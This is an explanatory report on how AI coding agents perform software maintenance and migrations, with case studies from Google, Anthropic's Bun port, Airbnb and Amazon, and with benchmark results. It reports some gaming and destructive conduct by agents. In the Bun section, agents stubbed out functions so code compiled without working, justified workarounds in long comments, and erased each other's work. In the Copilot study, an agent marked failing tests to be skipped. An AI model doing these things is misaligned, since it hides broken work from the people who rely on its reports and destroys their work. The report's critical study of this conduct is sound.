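# Automating software maintenance with AI agents: what works, what resists, and what it means for developers

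## What software maintenance is and what a coding agent does

Software maintenance is changing a program after people have started to use it. It includes fixing faults, keeping the program compatible with other software, adding features users ask for and tidying the code. Programmers used to do nearly all of it by hand, but coding agents now do part of it. A coding agent is a language model that reads a program's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it marks the task as done.

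### Why finished software needs work

Code does not wear out, but a working program still needs maintenance, largely because the libraries it relies on keep changing. These libraries, also called dependencies, are code written and updated by other people. A typical project has tens to thousands of them, according to *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022).

A short Python program might use Pillow, an image library, to shrink a photo and centre a caption near the bottom.

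```python
from PIL import Image, ImageDraw, ImageFont

caption = "Summer 2019"
photo = Image.open("beach.jpg").resize((800, 600), Image.ANTIALIAS)
font = ImageFont.truetype("caption.ttf", 24)
width = font.getsize(caption)[0]
ImageDraw.Draw(photo).text((400 - width / 2, 560), caption, font=font)
photo.save("beach-captioned.jpg")
```

On 1 July 2023 Pillow's developers released a version that this program cannot work with. The release notes, Pillow's *10.0.0 (2023-07-01)* (2023), list both `Image.ANTIALIAS` and `getsize` among the features removed. Programmers call a change in a library a breaking change if it stops programs that use the library from working until someone edits them. The program's owner could stay on the old version, but would then miss a security fix in the same release. The fix limits the length of text that Pillow will process, because attackers could use very long text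 to overwhelm a server. A website that lets strangers type captions needs this limit.

The first repair is to rename `Image.ANTIALIAS` to `Image.LANCZOS`, the replacement given in Pillow's *Deprecations and removals*. The second is harder because `getsize` returned a width and a height, while its replacement, `getbbox`, returns the four edges of the text, so the program has to subtract the left edge from the right to get the width. Someone who only swaps the names will see no error, but the `[0]` now picks out the left edge, which is close to zero, so the caption starts in the middle of the photo and runs off to the right.

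Pillow's developers had marked the old name for removal in April 2022, fifteen months ahead, according to a reply in the GitHub discussion *Image.ANTIALIAS dropped from Pillow 10*. Even the rename could take some thought. The web-scraping framework Scrapy used the same constant, and Lightrun's *DeprecationWarning* reproduces an issue about whether the new name exists in the oldest Pillow version that Scrapy supports, and what to do if it does not.

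A program's own code can also become harder to maintain over time. SWEBOK's *Software Maintenance*, a chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, summarises two decades of research, begun in the late 1960s, which found that large software is never complete and grows more complex unless someone works to simplify it. Programmers use the term technical debt for past shortcuts or neglect that make later changes harder.

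### The four kinds of maintenance

The usual categories of maintenance go back to Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson, who surveyed organisations' work in the late 1970s and sorted it into corrective, adaptive and perfective maintenance. Later standards added preventive maintenance. The definitions below follow the final draft of the current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), with examples from the caption program.

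- **Corrective** maintenance repairs problems that someone has discovered. Photos taken with the phone held upright come out sideways, and a programmer fixes it.
- **Adaptive** maintenance keeps a program usable when its environment changes. The edits for Pillow 10 belong here.
- **Perfective** maintenance improves the program for its users, or improves its documentation, speed or ease of modification. Users ask for coloured captions and get them.
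- **Preventive** maintenance corrects hidden faults before they cause trouble in use. A programmer notices that the program would overwrite an earlier photo of the same name, and adds a check before anyone loses one.

The boundaries between maintenance categories, and between maintenance and new development, are not sharp. University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* defines preventive maintenance as changes that make a program easier to maintain later, but the standard classes such changes as perfective. The standard also has a newer category, additive maintenance, for sizeable new features, though it states that larger changes can amount to new development. Most of the agent work that companies report on is migration, which means moving a program from one library, version, language or framework to another while keeping its behaviour. Migration is mainly adaptive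 maintenance.

### How much of the work is maintenance

The evidence is thin for the common claim that maintenance takes well over half of all software effort. *A Step towards Software Corrective Maintenance Using RCM model* (2009) puts the share at 60 to 70% and calls this "an admitted fact", but gives no measurement to support it. The international standard says only that maintenance consumes "a major share" of the money spent over a program's life.

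Lientz and Swanson surveyed 69 organisations in a pilot and 487 in a main study that began in late 1977. In the main study, development and systems staff spent on average half their time on maintenance. Of that maintenance, 51.3% was perfective, 23.6% adaptive, 21.7% corrective and 3.4% other. Writers have misquoted these numbers so often that one developer bought the original book to check them, and published the result on DZone as *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*.

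Maintenance's share of staff time depends on what counts as maintenance. Enhancements for customers alone made up 41.8% of the maintenance effort. Counting them as new development would reduce maintenance from 50% of staff time to about 29%, based on the same answers.

The measured share of corrective work depends as much on the method as on the definition. In *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003) point out that the pilot survey relied on managers' estimates, and doubt that many managers in 1978 had the records to make good ones. Only about half of the respondents said their answer to this question was based on reasonably accurate data. Schach and colleagues therefore classified actual changes in the Linux kernel, the GCC compilers and a commercial real-time product. Corrective work made up 53.4% of changes when they counted by module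 (roughly, by file) and 56.7% when they counted change log entries, compared with the 17.4% that managers estimated in the pilot survey.

The comparison sets numbers of changes against hours of work, but converting the changes to hours would probably widen that gap, because Schach and colleagues cite earlier research in which a fix took about 1.8 times the effort of a perfective change of similar size. A better objection is that operating systems, compilers and real-time software are very different from the business data processing that Lientz and Swanson asked about, so neither set of figures can safely be applied to other software.

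These percentages also can't be safely applied to the present. In the main survey, keeping up with changes in hardware and system software took 6.2% of maintenance effort, at a time when programs depended far less on other people's code. The University at Albany's overview advises taking the textbook percentages "with a grain of salt" and adds, "Unfortunately, they are all we have." A forecast of how much labour agents could save that assumes maintenance is 70% of the cost relies on a number nobody has properly measured.

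### The path of one change

Work on a change often begins with an issue, a written fault report or request. A programmer edits a copy of the code and runs the test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the program and compare its behaviour with what is expected. If something that worked before the edit fails after it, the edit has caused a regression. The programmer then opens a pull request, which submits the change for review, and a server usually runs the tests again (continuous integration, or CI). Another person inspects the change in code review. A maintainer, someone responsible for the codebase, decides whether to merge it into the main code. Users get merged changes with the next release.

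*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) examines an upgrade to js-wacz, a web-archiving tool that relied on glob, a library that finds files by pattern. Dependabot, a program that checks for new library versions, opened a pull request to move glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. It changed only the manifest, which lists the libraries a project needs, and the lockfile, which records their exact versions. The new version of glob offered its search function under a different name, so a person had to change the import and the call in the program, and update the tests that used the old function, before the maintainers could merge the upgrade.

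A change can pass every check on this path and still be unsafe. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026), Singer reported that an automated dependency upgrade had passed Spotify's checks, then failed in production and affected users. Review also becomes a bottleneck if edits arrive faster than people can review them.

### Update bots and rewriting rules

Developers were automating parts of this path well before language models. Dependabot, a tool from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, compares a project's listed versions with the latest releases and opens a pull request for each outdated library. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates*, it waits three days after a release by default so that new versions can settle, but not for security fixes. A person is then supposed to check the tests, read the release notes and merge.

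Dependabot does its limited job fairly well. A study by He and colleagues of 1,823 projects that used it found that maintainers merged about 70% of its ordinary pull requests, typically within about four hours. In 613 JavaScript projects, libraries were on average 49 days behind the latest release when the project adopted the bot and 25 days behind three months later. The lag had already been shrinking before adoption, but a regression that accounted for this trend still showed a significant drop. The sample favors the bot because it includes only projects that had merged at least ten of its pull requests.

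The complaints are about volume and trust. The median project in that study had received 204 Dependabot pull requests. Powell (2026) writes in *Triaging Dependabot With a Copilot Canvas* that each one is simple, but they arrive as a queue, and merging one can cause conflicts in others that touch the same lockfile. To help people judge the risk, Dependabot can show a compatibility score, which GitHub's *Dependabot security updates* defines as the percentage of CI runs that passed when other projects made the same update. These scores were too scarce to be of much use, according to He and colleagues. Many of the developers they surveyed merge when the tests pass and otherwise do the upgrade by hand. The bot changes the version number, but someone else has to repair the program if the change breaks it.

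Rule-based rewriting tools edit the program itself. OpenRewrite, an open-source tool that began with Java, turns source code into a tree, changes the tree according to a set of rules called a recipe, and prints it back as code with the original formatting. The tree also records the type of each element. OpenRewrite's *Lossless Semantic Trees (LST)* credits this type information for the accuracy of the tool's edits. Types would help with the caption program's `getsize`, for example, because Python has another function with that name, which reports a file's size. A plain search-and-replace would break every use of that other function, but a tool with type information can tell the two apart.

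Some recipes are short lists of existing recipes, and cronn (2025), a software firm that uses the tool, compares combining them to building with Lego. For anything new, a programmer has to write the transformation in code. A recipe makes the same edit in every file it changes, so a reviewer who trusts the recipe has little left to check.

But someone must foresee every form the old code can take. Renaming `ANTIALIAS` needs one rule. Replacing `getsize` is harder because one program may use only the width, another may pass the width and height to a function in another file, and a third may wrap the call in its own helper. Google has used such tools on its own code for years, and *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024) reports that they work well when changes are uniform and have few edge cases. It gives Google Ads' move from 32-bit to 64-bit identifiers, made because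 the old numbers were about to run out, as a counterexample. The identifiers appeared in tens of thousands of places, often stored as ordinary integers, so their type did not distinguish them from other numbers. A person can usually recognize them from the names and the surrounding code, and a language model often can too.

### The loop of a coding agent

Google's 2024 system put a language model inside a fixed procedure. An engineer located the code to change, the model wrote the edits, and the system compiled them and ran the tests. If either step failed, the system gave the model the error message and prompted it for a fix. In a coding agent, the model also chooses the steps. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out each action the model requests and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action.

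Suppose someone tells an agent to move the caption program to Pillow 10. A plausible run goes like this:

1. **Read.** It searches the files for uses of Pillow and opens the library's list of removals.
2. **Plan.** It lists the places that need changing.
3. **Edit.** It installs the new version and replaces `ANTIALIAS`, but overlooks `getsize`.
4. **Run.** It starts the program or its test suite.
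5. **Inspect.** It reads the error, which names `getsize` as missing.
6. **Repeat.** It looks up `getbbox`, rewrites the width calculation and runs the tests again, until it finds nothing left to fix.

Autocomplete, the earlier form of AI help with code, does only a small part of this. It suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types. The programmer still decides which file to open, runs the program and works out what any errors mean. With an agent, the programmer states the goal and gets back a finished change to review.

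Running the code lets an agent catch many of its mistakes, but only those that produce a visible failure. If the agent had just replaced `getsize` with `getbbox`, the program would have run without an error but misplaced the caption. A test that checks only whether the program saves a file would have passed, and nothing would have prompted the agent to check the caption's position.

Companies now sell this loop as an extension of the update bot. *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* (Jiang, 2026) announced a Microsoft service in October 2026 in which a developer picks a security alert about a library and an agent explores the repository (the project's stored files and their history), drafts a change, refines it and opens a pull request with an explanation. Teams can give the agent written instructions, such as their own procedure for updating packages, and they still decide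 what to merge. Agents can also use fixed rules. Moderne, the company behind OpenRewrite, offers its recipes to coding agents as tools, so an agent can run a recipe for the uniform edits and write the irregular ones itself.

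## How companies migrate code with agents and what they report saving

Google, Anthropic, Airbnb and Amazon have each published accounts of large migrations in which language models wrote most of the code, and all report large savings. Google's account of changing 32-bit identifiers to 64-bit shows the individual steps most clearly. In that migration, the model works within a fixed procedure, while Anthropic's 2026 migrations use dozens of coding agents at once.

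### Google's identifier migration, step by step

Google Ads was running out of the 32-bit numbers it used to identify users, merchants and campaigns, which go up to only 2,147,483,647. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain the fix in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* using an invented toy shop, whose `toy_id` has to grow from 32 bits to 64. Here are two lines of the shop's code, slightly simplified.

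```java
int toyId = toy.getToyId();
boolean isNew = firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31);
```

The first line has to change because a Java `int` holds only 32 bits. The second has to change because the shop marks newer toys by setting the first bit of the number, and the code checks that bit by its position, which is 31 in a 32-bit number and 63 in a 64-bit one. This problem is harder to see because the program still compiles if a developer leaves the 31 unchanged, but it checks the wrong bit.

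Google's developers had earlier migrated one identifier by hand, which took about two years. They searched the code for names such as `getToyId` and edited what they found. A text search finds the second line above but doesn't show that the 31 is wrong. It also returns unrelated fields with similar names.

The newer procedure starts with program analysis. A developer names the field, and Kythe, Google's index of its own code, lists every place that refers to it. The system then looks up the references to those places, and so on, up to five steps from the field. The search can miss a few places beyond that distance, and it returns many that need no change. Fixed rules decide whether most of the results need a change. For example, a test that uses −5 as an identifier needs a new value, because −5 fits in 32 bits and so doesn't test the larger size. A line that only defines a class can stay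 as it is. Developers check the results that the rules can't classify.

The model mainly writes the edits. Google used a version of Gemini that it had trained further on its own code. For each file, the model receives the full text, comments marking the suspect lines and a few sentences of instructions: make `toy_id` a 64-bit number, update whatever refers to it, and use values above ten billion in the tests. It can also edit lines that the search did not mark, so the search doesn't have to be exact. In one case, the system marked three lines, and the model changed only the starting value that all three used.

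The system makes three attempts at each file and puts the results through six checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Did the model return a complete answer?
2. Did anything change besides the spacing?
3. Does the file still parse, and does its structure differ from the original?
4. Was the change necessary?
5. Does the program build?
6. Do the tests pass?

Only the fourth check uses the model, which gets both versions of the file and answers yes or no.

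In this study, a file that failed went to a developer. Google's general migration toolkit can also return build and test errors to the model for repair. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) report in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that Google had trained the model to make these repairs on many past failures paired with the edits that fixed them.

People do most of the rest. A developer looks through every changed file, corrects it where necessary and sends it to the people who own that code, because no single team knows all the code that uses an identifier. The 595 changes in the study went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. Most identifiers needed nothing more after review, but for two that many teams used, Google released the changes slowly and watched for side effects, without help from the system.

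### What Google's figures measure

Three developers used the system to migrate 39 identifiers over twelve months. Ziftci and colleagues report that the model generated 74.45% of the code changes and 69.46% of the edits. The first figure is high because it includes every change the model started, even those that developers partly rewrote. Of the 595 changes, developers kept 214 (36%) as the model wrote them, altered another 229, and wrote the remaining 152 themselves.

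The second figure counts characters. The model's share is the number that differ between the original file and the model's version, and the developers' share is the number that differ between the model's version and the final one. A needless edit by the model that a developer undoes counts once on each side. This probably happened often, since Nikolov and colleagues write that people had to undo at least some of the model's changes in most cases.

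Two of the 39 identifiers account for half the edits. They are also the two that needed a slow release, so the model saved the most typing in the migrations where typing was least likely to cause delays.

The developers estimated that the system halved the total time compared with their earlier migrations. But nobody timed the work or used a comparison group, and the developers' feedback had helped shape the tool. Ziftci and colleagues note that the estimate roughly agrees with the model's share of the edits, measured in characters. This is weak support, because character counts are a poor measure of effort when the hard part is noticing, for example, that a 31 should be a 63.

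The estimate does at least cover the whole job. Nikolov and colleagues count a migration as a success only if AI saves half the total time, including the search, the reviews and the release. They add that the saving on code edits alone was larger in every case they studied, so a company that measured only the time spent writing code would report a larger saving from the same project.

Newer models would probably avoid some of the failures in the study, which occurred because files were too long for the model or because it had been trained on too little Dart, one of the programming languages Google uses. Other failures had little to do with the model. Some tests were failing before the migration, so even a correct edit could not pass them. Other tests compared results with stored outputs that a developer had to regenerate with a separate tool.

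Results in Google's other migrations depended heavily on how the code was structured. In three months, one group of teams moved 5,359 test files from JUnit 3, an old version of a Java testing library, to the newer JUnit 4. The teams committed about 87% of the model's code unchanged. Reviewers were the bottleneck, so the teams limited how many changes they generated each week.

Replacing Joda, a library for dates and times, was harder. Some Joda types have no direct equivalent in the standard Java library, and changing a widely used interface can affect hundreds of files. When one component was ready to move and its neighbour was not, the new code had to convert between the old and new types. Nikolov and colleagues report a saving of about 89%, but only for small groups of connected files. Team leads estimated this figure by comparing a set of changes with their past experience of doing the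 work by hand. The full migration was still under way.

### Anthropic's procedure and the Bun port

Anthropic sells the coding agent Claude Code, so its account of migrating code with it is also advertising. The main example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust.

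Bun moved from Zig to Rust because it had a long list of memory leaks and crashes. Zig programmers have to free memory themselves. Forgetting to do so causes a leak, and freeing the same memory twice can crash the program. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

Anthropic (2026) recommends starting with tests that can run against both the old program and the new one, to judge the result. It advises running these tests on deliberately broken code first, to confirm that they fail. Bun already had a large test suite in TypeScript, which was neither the old language nor the new one, so the same tests worked before and after the port.

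The next step is to prepare three documents. The rulebook explains how to translate each common pattern from the old language to the new. The dependency map shows which files rely on which others, and therefore what to translate first or together. The gap inventory lists what the new language requires but the old code doesn't state. For Bun, this meant working out how long each piece of memory had to last. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes spending about three hours discussing the translation rules with the model before it wrote them up.

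The agents then translated three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files into Rust as a trial. According to Anthropic, one agent followed the rulebook, another wrote the code as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third turned the differences between the two versions into new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole translation.

The full translation still started badly because the agents were sharing one copy of the code, and within about two minutes they were running commands that set aside or erased one another's work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies, with 16 agents on each. Two other agents reviewed every translated file. They saw only the changed code, not the translating agent's reasoning, and were told to look for reasons the code was wrong.

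None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through in parallel. Some agents cleared errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both practices stopped within a few hours.

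Once the code compiled, the agents got Bun's basic commands to run, then ran the test suite to compare its behaviour with the old version's. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, all the tests passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged about a million new lines of code. Sumner reports that no tests were missing or switched off.

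When an error kept coming back, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting each file. Anthropic treats this as the main lesson of the project. This approach makes good rules and tests more important than usual, since a person reads only a fraction of the code.

The tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, would have cost a customer about $165,000. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that Anthropic's own cost was lower because it sells tokens at a profit. The $165,000 covers only the tokens used up to the merge, and leaves out Sumner's time, the 11 rounds of security review that followed and the repair of later defects. Gergely's newsletter, which published the piece, is independent of Anthropic but takes most of its facts from Sumner's account. It lists some conditions for repeating the result: a motivated engineer who knows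 the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well the attempt will go.

Most programs don't have tests like Bun's. Anthropic's second example is an internal tool that Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs group, moved from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Krieger had the agent write a script that ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and compared the results. He also ran the migration three times, improving the rules after each attempt and keeping only the last version. An agent then wrote a larger set of tests and ran them for four nights, fixing the faults they found. This approach only works if the old program still runs, and it treats whatever the old program does as correct.

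### The defects that Bun's tests missed

Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the port, all of which passed the full test suite and have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified pair of lines.

```text
Zig:   assert(insert(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected)
```

Both lines insert a file into a list and check the result. Zig always performs the insertion, but Rust treats the line as a check for developers only and removes it from the version that users receive. So the file never got into the list, and a feature that refreshes a web page while a programmer edits it broke for some projects. Developers running a debug build would not have seen the fault.

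Another regression came from a temporary value that stayed in the code. An agent had set a block size to 64, with a comment that a later stage would supply the real value. The temporary value cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The most pointed criticism of the port comes from Kelley (2026), who asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be enough to approve a million unreviewed lines. Andrew Kelley created Zig, and the post is openly hostile to Sumner, but the question is a good one. A test suite that is poor at finding rare memory errors can still be good at showing that a new version behaves differently from the old one. However, it can only do this for behaviour it exercises, and it did not exercise the behaviour that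 broke in the 19 regressions. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since agents reviewed every file and Sumner read a good deal of the code, but no person could have read all of it in 11 days.

Kelley also objects that Sumner, in his post, credits the rewrite with improvements that came from other work. Sumner's figures partly support this. The Linux version of Bun shrank by 18 MB, and the initial rewrite accounts for 6.8 MB of that.

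The main benefit has some outside support. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, tried a script that made the old version leak memory. The old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. A fault that had frozen Prisma's database connections also disappeared. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, evidence that Anthropic had shipped the port to its own customers.

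Rust's protection is incomplete, however. Programmers can mark code as `unsafe`, which allows operations that the compiler can't check. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 places marked this way. Sumner says they make up about 4% of the code and expects that share to fall. Code not marked `unsafe` also had at least one memory bug. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarises a report from the same month about a function that could leave the program pointing at memory it no longer owned.

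The 19 regressions were counted in July, before the general release of the Rust version on 20 August. In the notes for the next version, 1.4.1, Bun's developers label about 15 more bugs as regressions introduced in the August release. One ended some web requests too early, and another broke a common way of deleting folders. Some of these bugs may not have come from the port, because the developers also rewrote Bun's handling of web connections and data streams for that release. But the port could well have caused more than 19 regressions in total.

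### Airbnb's test files

Airbnb does not sell coding tools, so it has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes how Airbnb moved nearly 3,500 test files from Enzyme to React Testing Library. Both libraries test parts of web pages, but they work so differently that the tests could not be converted just by changing names. The migration took six weeks, whereas Airbnb had estimated that doing it by hand would take 1.5 years of engineering time.

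The system processed each file in stages, first rewriting it, then getting its tests to pass, then fixing style and type problems. If a file failed a stage, the system sent the model the errors and the file's latest version and tried again. Retrying was enough for many simple and medium files, most of which succeeded within ten attempts. Harder files needed more context, and the prompts eventually included as many as 50 related files. Choosing the right files to include helped more than improving the wording of the instructions.

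The first large run completed 75% of the files in four hours. Engineers then looked for errors that many of the remaining files shared, adjusted the prompts using a sample of five to ten files, and ran everything again. After four days of repeating this process, 97% of the files were complete. By then the system had retried many of the difficult files 50 to 100 times, and the engineers finished just under 100 files by hand in another week.

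The large run, the adjustments and the manual work took less than two weeks in total, so much of the six weeks presumably went into building the system. A company with 50 files to migrate might not save as much time as it spent building such a system.

The 1.5 years was a forecast, so nobody knows how long the manual work would have taken, and it might have been longer. Gergely describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one then needs.

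A bigger uncertainty is whether the new tests are as good as the old ones. In most migrations the tests check the agent's work, but here the agent was rewriting the tests. A test that has lost its most important check will still pass. Covey-Brandt reports that the new test files kept the original intent and the overall code coverage, which is the share of the code that runs during testing. But coverage would not reveal a missing check, because a line of code can run without any test checking its result. Google's JUnit migration has the same problem.

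### Amazon's 4,500 developer-years

Amazon reports by far the largest saving. In August 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that Amazon Q, an assistant the company sells, had cut the average time to upgrade a program to Java 17 from 50 developer-days to a few hours. He put the total saving at 4,500 developer-years. In the same post, quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that developers accepted 79% of the generated changes without editing them.

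A developer works about 225 days a year, so 4,500 developer-years is roughly a million days. At 50 days per program, that would be about 20,000 upgrades. But Jassy said 30,000 programs on an earnings call that summer, according to Digiday, which would mean about 34 days each instead of the 50 in the post.

Both per-program numbers are assumptions about work that developers did not do. AWS, the part of Amazon that sells the tool, says it estimated the saving from the number of libraries it had upgraded, since one library typically takes a developer "a day or more". At one day each, a saving of 34 days means 34 libraries per program, which fits AWS's remark that many programs have dozens. If the true average were half a day, the saving would be about half as large.

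Half a day is plausible. Someone who has upgraded a library in one program will usually be faster in the next. The saving Amazon credits to its assistant is also measured against upgrades done entirely by hand. Rule-based tools such as OpenRewrite could already do part of that work, so some of the saving was available without a language model.

Customers report much smaller savings than Amazon, whose drop from 50 days to a few hours is a saving of about 99%. AWS News' *Accelerate application upgrades with Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation* (2024) gives a range of 36 to 42%. At Amazon's own conference, the payroll company ADP reported saving 60% on more than 40 Java services, according to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. AWS chose to present these customers, so typical savings may be lower. Part of the gap could come from what each company counted, for instance if Amazon's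 few hours leave out testing and release. If Amazon had saved 40%, its total saving would be about 1,800 developer-years.

### Labour freed and work nobody would have done

No company in these cases did the same migration both ways and timed it. The table shows where each comparison comes from.

| Migration | Reported saving | Basis for the time by hand | Does the company sell the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
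| Google, identifiers | Half the time | Estimate by three developers who had done earlier migrations | No, but it sells other versions of the model |
| Google, Joda | About 89% on small groups of files | Judgement of team leads | No, but it sells other versions of the model |
| Anthropic, Bun | 11 days instead of a year for three engineers | Sumner's estimate | Yes |
| Airbnb, test files | Six weeks instead of 1.5 years | Company forecast | No |
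| Amazon, Java | A few hours instead of 50 days | Assumed time per library | Yes |

A tool frees a developer's time only if the developer would otherwise have done the work, so even a perfect estimate of the time by hand would not show how much labour a migration freed. Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, but writes, "We never would've done that." The realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. The port therefore did not free three years of labour. It used some of Sumner's time and $165,000 of tokens to produce a better program, and any labour it saves will come later, from having fewer bugs to fix.

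By contrast, Google had to migrate its identifiers because the numbers were going to run out, so halving the time would save real labour. But Nikolov and colleagues also describe finishing migrations that had stalled for years. Airbnb's migration falls in between. The company had been writing new tests in the new library since 2020, but thousands of old files still had to be migrated, and it is hard to know when anyone would have done it.

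A tool can even increase the time a company spends on maintenance, if it leads the company to upgrade more programs. Suppose a company has 100 programs to upgrade, and each takes 50 days by hand or 30 with a tool. If it upgrades all of them with the tool, it can report that it saved 2,000 days. But if it would have upgraded only 50 of them by hand, it has spent 3,000 days instead of 2,500. The 50 extra upgrades may be well worth having, but its developers have 500 fewer days for other work. With a 40% saving per program, a company that upgrades everything frees labour only if it would have done more than 60% of the upgrades anyway.

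Amazon probably did many upgrades that it would otherwise have postponed. In the same post, Jassy says such work is "either dreaded or put off for more exciting work". AWS describes the saving as 4,500 years of work for over a thousand developers. If there were close to a thousand developers, each would have had to spend more than four years on nothing but Java upgrades. Amazon probably wouldn't have done that much work by hand, and certainly not in the six months or so that the upgrades took.

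This also affects Amazon's other headline figure, $260 million a year from better performance, which AWS based on the number of servers it could remove after the upgrades. For programs Amazon would have upgraded by hand anyway, the tool saved labour, but server costs would eventually have fallen without it. For programs Amazon would otherwise have left alone, the tool lowered server costs but saved no labour. Crediting the tool with both savings in full counts some of the benefit twice.

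## How well agents migrate libraries in controlled tests

In code migration tests published in 2026, the success rate of the best agent in each study ranged from 25% to 99%. A 2025 model scored 99% while a newer model scored 25%, so the spread is due more to differences in the tasks and in how researchers define success than to progress in AI.

Companies rarely check whether migrated code still does everything the old code did. Researchers can check this more thoroughly with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every agent attempts under the same conditions. They usually already have a working migration for each task, and they can run the agent's code against tests the agent has never seen.

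### A version change that fails silently

SQLAlchemy is a Python library for reading and writing databases. Suppose a bicycle hire shop uses it to record that Ana has taken bicycle 7. Here is the code for version 1, then for version 2.

```python
# SQLAlchemy 1
with engine.connect() as db:
    db.execute("UPDATE bikes SET rider = 'Ana' WHERE id = 7")

# SQLAlchemy 2
with engine.connect() as db:
    db.execute(text("UPDATE bikes SET rider = 'Ana' WHERE id = 7"))
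    db.commit()
```

SQLAlchemy 2 no longer accepts a database command as a plain string, so a programmer has to wrap it in `text()`. The edit is mechanical because it is the same everywhere in the program, and a command left unwrapped causes an error the first time its line runs.

The new `db.commit()` line is easier to miss. Version 1 saved a change like this automatically. Version 2 discards it without an error message when the connection closes, unless the program has called `commit`. If the shop's programmer adds only `text()`, the program will appear to hire out bicycles but keep no record of who has them. A test can catch this mistake by opening a new connection and looking up bicycle 7, but a test that just runs the code will pass.

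### Every call updated, most tests failing

In *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration*, Almeida, Xavier and Valente (2025) tested GitHub's Copilot Agent Mode on this upgrade, using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The agent attempted the upgrade once in each of ten open-source applications. Whenever it asked a question, the researchers replied "keep going".

One measure of the results was migration coverage, the share of places needing a change that the agent changed correctly. Median coverage across the ten applications was 100%, but the median share of tests that passed fell from 100% before the migration to 39.75% after.

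Both figures can be true because migration coverage measures each edit separately, while a test runs many lines together. Suppose the list of required changes for the bicycle program contains only `text()`. An agent that adds it but leaves out `commit` gets 100% coverage, then fails every test that looks the bicycle up again. In one of the ten applications, the migrated code wrote the two parts of a label in the wrong order. In another, one file tried to load another that was only partly loaded, an error that can stop a whole test suite no matter how many edits are correct.

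The agent also interfered with some tests. In the application db_to_sqlite, it marked 18 of the 19 failing tests to be skipped if a particular library was missing. The researchers installed the library and ran those tests, which still failed.

Coverage was worse over all ten applications combined than the median suggests. The agent correctly changed only 45% of the places, mainly because one application had 124 of them and the agent managed about a tenth. The researchers' instructions were partly to blame. They had also asked for code that works with asyncio, Python's system for doing other work while waiting for something slow, but the application used an old version of the casbin library that didn't support it. The agent installed an add-on that didn't help, then got stuck in a loop until the researchers stopped it. Updating casbin would have been enough. Almeida and colleagues call asyncio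 a core requirement of the upgrade, but SQLAlchemy 2 works without it, so a plain upgrade would probably have gone better.

The median of 39.75% is also doubtful. The paper reports that five of the ten applications passed more than 80% of their tests, which would put the median above 40%, and one passage gives it as 53.61%. Whichever figure is right, only two of the ten applications passed all their tests after migration.

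### Swapping one library for another

A version upgrade usually comes with notes on what changed, but a developer who replaces a library with a competing one has to work out which functions correspond, and some have no exact counterpart.

In *MIGRATELIB*, Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025) had three 2024 models repeat 314 library replacements that Python developers had already made. They compared each model's edits with the developer's and accepted alternatives that worked equally well. Llama 3.1 got 26% of the migrations fully right, GPT-4o mini 49% and GPT-4o 57%. The models were not working as agents, since they received one file at a time and could not run anything. Llama scored low largely because it did not return all the files in 42% of cases, often due to its length limit.

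GPT-4o did much better on single changes, getting 94% of them right. But a small error rate adds up over a whole migration, which averaged about nine changes. If each change has a 94% chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is 0.94⁹, or 57%. This matches the measured score exactly, though partly by luck, because migrations vary in size and the 94% leaves out files that the model failed to return properly. In one typical mistake, GPT-4o replaced a command that sends data to a website with one that fetches data from it.

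Even the 57% figure may be too high, because the developers had made all 314 changes before the models' training data ended, so that data could have included them.

Islam and colleagues then built MigrateLib, a tool that uses GPT-4o within a fixed procedure, much as Google did for its identifiers. It finds the files that use the old library, has the model rewrite them and runs the tests. If tests fail, it uses ordinary code to repair two common faults, restoring passages the model left out and adapting the code that calls any function the model made asynchronous.

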